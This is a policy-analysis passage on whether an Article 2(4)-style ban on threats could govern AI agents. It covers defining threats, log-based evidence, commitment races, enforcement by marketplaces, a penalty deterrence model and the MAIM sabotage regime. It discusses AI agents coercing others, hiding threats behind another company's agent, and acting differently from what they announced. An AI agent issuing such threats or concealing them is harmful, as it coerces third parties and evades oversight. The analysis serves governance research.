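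The same ability makes threats more believable. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Victims have more reason to pay if the attacker can guarantee to restore the files. Coercion with AI-controlled weapons could also become more common if attackers can attach credible threats to complicated demands. One possible answer is to let agents make commitments but forbid them to threaten each other. Hammond and colleagues recommend a looser approach: working out which kinds of commitment agents should be free to make, and in which fields.

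No published work appears to apply Article 2(4) to AI agents themselves. The article binds states, and the closest scholarship is about states that use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) deals with intention and causation. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that obey their owners unless an instruction would breach a designated treaty, but it concentrates on new treaties about AI and leaves older ones to later work. The comparison below is therefore inferred from how the Charter's rule has worked among states, and nobody has tested it on agents.

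### What would count as a threat

Article 2(4) does not define a threat, but it covers only threats of armed force. Most AI agents have no weapons, so a ban on threats among them would have to specify which other harms they may not threaten.

A ban could start from Oesterheld and colleagues' account, in which the threatener announces a harmful act that it would otherwise have no interest in. Suppose a purchasing agent would rather buy elsewhere than pay a supplier's current price. If it tells the supplier that it will buy elsewhere unless the price comes down, it is only bargaining. But if it says it will flood the supplier's website with false reviews, it is making a threat, because the reviews are useful to it only as pressure.

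This definition is not quite right for a ban. It leaves out a threat by a competitor that would profit from the false reviews whether or not the supplier gave in. It also covers some demands that the law should allow. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes an agent that pays for data, does not receive it, and sues or demands a refund. If the refund is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, the agent has no reason to sue except to put pressure on the seller, yet "refund me or I will sue" is an ordinary way to settle a dispute. A workable ban would need a list of forbidden harms as well as a definition.

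Investigators could have better evidence about an AI agent than judges have about a government. The judges in the Corfu Channel case had Admiralty telegrams. An agent may leave complete logs, and a tester can run the same code many times with different inputs, which nobody can do with a government. The tester could make the target of a threat refuse in one run and give in during another, and see whether the agent carries out the threatened harm.

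But Hammond and colleagues report that the idea of agents reading each other's code has yet to find practical applications. An agent built on a language model has no line of code where its intentions can be read, and in Payne's simulated crises the models' actions often differed from what they had announced. An owner could also hide the commitment by paying another company's agent to retaliate, so that its own agent's logs contained only a polite request. A threat works only if the target learns of it, though, so investigators should begin with the messages and other signals that reached the target.

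### Whether to allow defensive threats

The 1996 test allows a state to warn that it will defend itself. An AI agent has a weaker case for such an exception, because its owner can restore it from a copy if an attacker deletes it, and can usually ask the police or a court for help. However, the agent may be protecting something that has no copy, such as a hospital's power supply, and the police may take days to respond.

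An agent can also defend itself without threatening anyone, by committing to refuse demands. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can protect against threats as well as make them, and compare this with a government's refusal to negotiate with terrorists. Refusing a demand doesn't threaten harm, so a ban could allow it. But a government that refuses to negotiate may lose some hostages now to save more lives later. If the threatening agent has also committed to its threat, neither side can back down and the harm follows. Each side then has a reason to commit before the other does, perhaps before it knows enough about the dispute, which Hammond and colleagues call a "commitment race".

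Surrogate goals would limit the damage from threats by giving the other side something harmless to threaten. But a ban on all threats would also forbid the harmless ones that an owner wants to attract.

The best argument against a broad exception for defence is that it could weaken human control. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, so an owner who relies on automatic retaliation has an incentive to remove the human. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a system makes retaliation more certain but leaves little chance to stop a launch caused by a false alarm. A ban that allowed agents to make defensive threats could still require that a person be able to cancel the retaliation, though this would make the threats somewhat less convincing.

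### Who would judge

International courts can rarely hear a dispute about a threat, because the states involved must consent. But most agents will belong to people and companies that a national court can summon without their consent. A marketplace could also require owners to accept arbitration before their agents may trade. This is probably the greatest advantage a ban on threats among agents would have over Article 2(4), although it would not extend to agents that governments operate, or to owners in countries that refuse to cooperate.

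The speed of AI agents reduces this advantage. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues note that high-frequency trading programs are widely thought to have contributed to this "flash crash", though later studies concluded that they did not cause it. An AI agent could threaten another, obtain a payment and move the money abroad before any judge learned of it. Regulators might respond with automatic pauses, like the halt in trading during the flash crash. A pause does not require anyone to decide who is right, but a badly timed one could stop the victim from protecting itself.

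Agents could judge their own conduct much faster. Maas and Olasunkanmi envisage agents that check a planned action against a treaty and refuse to take it if it would be a breach. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions their assumption that an AI system can reflect on legal issues and decide in this way. Even if a system could, it would resemble a government that decides for itself whether its force is proportionate. Maas and Olasunkanmi also consider having special arbitral or judicial bodies interpret the treaties, which would help if those bodies could act in time.

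Adding a human supervisor does not necessarily solve the problem. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

### Who would enforce the ban

The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves. AI agents have no such power, and they depend on others for computing, payment accounts and network access, so a marketplace or cloud provider can cut one off within seconds.

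However, the companies best placed to enforce a ban may not want to. A marketplace may run the largest agents trading on it, or earn most of its fees from one customer. Hammond and colleagues also raise the possibility that a handful of models will make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. If one of those models proved prone to making threats, cutting it off would also stop the work of many innocent users. That could make its developer too important to punish, much as the veto protects a permanent member of the Security Council.

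The Charter requires a Council member to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute, and extending that rule to penalties would be a partial remedy. A marketplace could give the decision on penalties to a body that the accused company neither owns nor funds. That would not help if the agents belonged to a powerful government, because a complaint about their threats would go to the Security Council, just as a complaint about warships would.

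### What penalty would follow

States that make unlawful threats seldom face more than a declaration or the loss of a treaty. A simple model shows how large a penalty would have to be to change an agent's decision. Let q be the chance that the target gives in, g the gain if it does, and c the expected cost of the threat, including the cost of carrying it out after a refusal. Let p be the chance that the threatener is penalised and s the size of the penalty. The threat pays when:

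q × g > c + p × s

Suppose an agent's threat has a 40% chance of extracting 100, at an expected cost of 10. The agent expects to net 30 (40 minus 10), so the expected penalty must exceed 30 to deter the threat. The penalty itself must then exceed 60 if threateners are penalized half the time, or 3,000 if they are penalized one time in a hundred.

| Chance of a penalty | Penalty must exceed, if 40% of targets give in | Penalty must exceed, if 20% of targets give in |
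|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 20 |
| 10% | 300 | 100 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0% | No penalty works | No penalty works |

The last row roughly describes a state that can veto every response. If only 10% of targets give in, the expected gain from a threat just equals the loss, so the threat brings no net gain even without a penalty. Training agents to resist threats can therefore discourage threats as much as punishing the agents that make them.

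Raising the penalty is a poor substitute for catching more offenders. Judges may hesitate to impose a penalty of 3,000, which is thirty times what the agent hoped to gain, and the owner may be unable to pay it. If the owner has only 500 to lose, the ban deters the threat only if the chance of a penalty is above 6%.

Cancelling what a threatener gains, as Article 52 of the Vienna Convention does with treaties, is weaker still. If a marketplace reversed half of all deals made under threat and did nothing else, the agent would still expect to gain 20 at a cost of 10. The marketplace would have to reverse at least three-quarters of those deals to make the threat unprofitable.

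It is also unclear whom to penalise. Deleting an agent achieves little if its owner can start another copy. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) notes that AIs can "copy, split, merge, and swarm at will". It distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which tells one agent from another. Thin identification is enough to fine an owner. The Law-Following AI framework, which Hernandez Delgado (2025) evaluates critically in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, would instead place legal duties on agents themselves without making them legal persons. Such a duty deters only if the agent or its owner has something to lose.

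Copies of an AI agent can make enforcement easier if their owner keeps good records. Suppose 100 copies each threaten a different target. If investigators have an independent 1% chance of detecting each threat, they have a 63% chance of detecting at least one. If that case leads them to the owner's logs, and so to the other 99 threats, a fine of about 48 per threat is enough to deter the owner, instead of more than 3,000. This advantage disappears if the owner has hidden behind a separate company for each copy.

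The model depends on someone weighing costs and benefits. An agent might make threats because of a quirk in its training, regardless of the likely penalty. Fines could still work by giving its owner a reason to retrain or replace the agent.

### The 1996 test or a flat ban

A rule modelled on the 1996 test would forbid agents from threatening any act they could not lawfully carry out. Applying it requires that someone has already decided what is lawful. National law settles much of this for ordinary commercial disputes. For example, an agent's owner may sue a debtor but may not hack the debtor's computers. The law on cyber operations between states is less settled. The National (2026) explained that it is unclear when an attack through a computer network counts as "force" or entitles the victim to defend itself. A state's cyber agent that applied the 1996 test would therefore face the same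 uncertainty about which threats it could make.

The test would also miss some obvious abuses if a court read it as permitting every threat of a lawful act. Many legal systems punish people who demand money to keep a true secret, even where revealing the secret would be legal. A rule for agents should therefore say that a threat can be unlawful even when the threatened act is lawful.

Under a flat ban, a monitor would only have to recognise a threat, not judge whether the threatened act would be proportionate, which is an advantage when agents act in milliseconds. But a ban with no exceptions would forbid a hospital's agent from warning an intruder that it will block the intruder's account, even though the agent could lawfully block the account without warning. Owners who rely on deterrence may also refuse to join, as nuclear-armed states have stayed out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of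 Nuclear Weapons. A marketplace has more leverage than that treaty's members because it can exclude agents whose owners reject the rule, but the largest owners could take their business elsewhere.

A flat ban on threats also needs a rule against the threatened harm. Otherwise an agent barred from threatening to delete a rival's data might delete it without warning, as states have seized land without an ultimatum.

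For commercial agents, the most practical design is probably between the two. A marketplace could list harms that no agent may threaten for any reason, such as destroying data, spreading falsehoods or damaging equipment. Agents could still warn that they will sue, refuse to trade or block an account. The list would settle lawfulness in advance, as the 1996 test requires, and would be short enough for monitors to apply quickly. It would not cover new kinds of harm until someone added them.

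### Deterrence between AI powers

Any rule for agents that governments operate will be harder to agree on, because governments may come to rely on threats to control AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence regime for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. The sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate through cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also doubt that treaties would hold without a threat of force behind them.

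MAIM concerns threats between governments, not between agents. But governments might well use agents to track a rival's progress and to prepare or carry out cyberattacks. A government that relied on such threats would have little interest in a rule that barred its agents from making them.

Under the 1996 test, the legality of MAIM depends on the kind of sabotage threatened. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concludes that the vast majority of cyber operations would probably fall below the threshold for a use of force. Threatening such an operation would not breach Article 2(4), though it might breach other rules. Bombing a data centre is plainly a use of force, and training a powerful AI model is not an armed attack. Without an actual or imminent attack, threatening to bomb the data centre would be unlawful for much the same reason as the American threats over Iran's nuclear programme.

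The proposal is also partly compellence, because Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. If the threatened sabotage amounted to unlawful force, a treaty that a state signed to avoid it could be void under Article 52, which would leave the inspectors without a legal basis.

Critics mostly question whether MAIM would work as a strategy. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the case for inspections is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI research also speeds up gradually, so a rival could advance in small steps without clearly crossing a red line. And sabotage might only delay a project. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably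 affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI argues that if delay would not deter a government, its rivals would have to threaten wider attacks, which are more likely to escalate.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* adds that a victim might not know who sabotaged it or be able to retaliate.

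Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the case that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that states will consider sabotage anyway, and that the task is to make the result stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that a regime of threatened sabotage "may be a default", but describes its likelihood and stability as very uncertain. The prediction suggests that powerful governments would resist a flat ban on threats, but even if it is right, it does not show that the threats would be lawful or would work.

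MIRI does not reject threats, but it wants states to draw their red lines earlier, at advanced chip-making or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. Its essay begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international agreement whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a treaty would need a legal basis for the strike, because states cannot lawfully agree among themselves to use force against another state that has not consented. The Security Council could authorise the strike, but only if no permanent member vetoed it.

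Others would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. In the model above, resilience lowers q, the chance that a threat succeeds. It also needs neither a court nor an agreed definition of a threat. But a state whose data centres could survive sabotage would have less reason to abandon the project its rivals feared.
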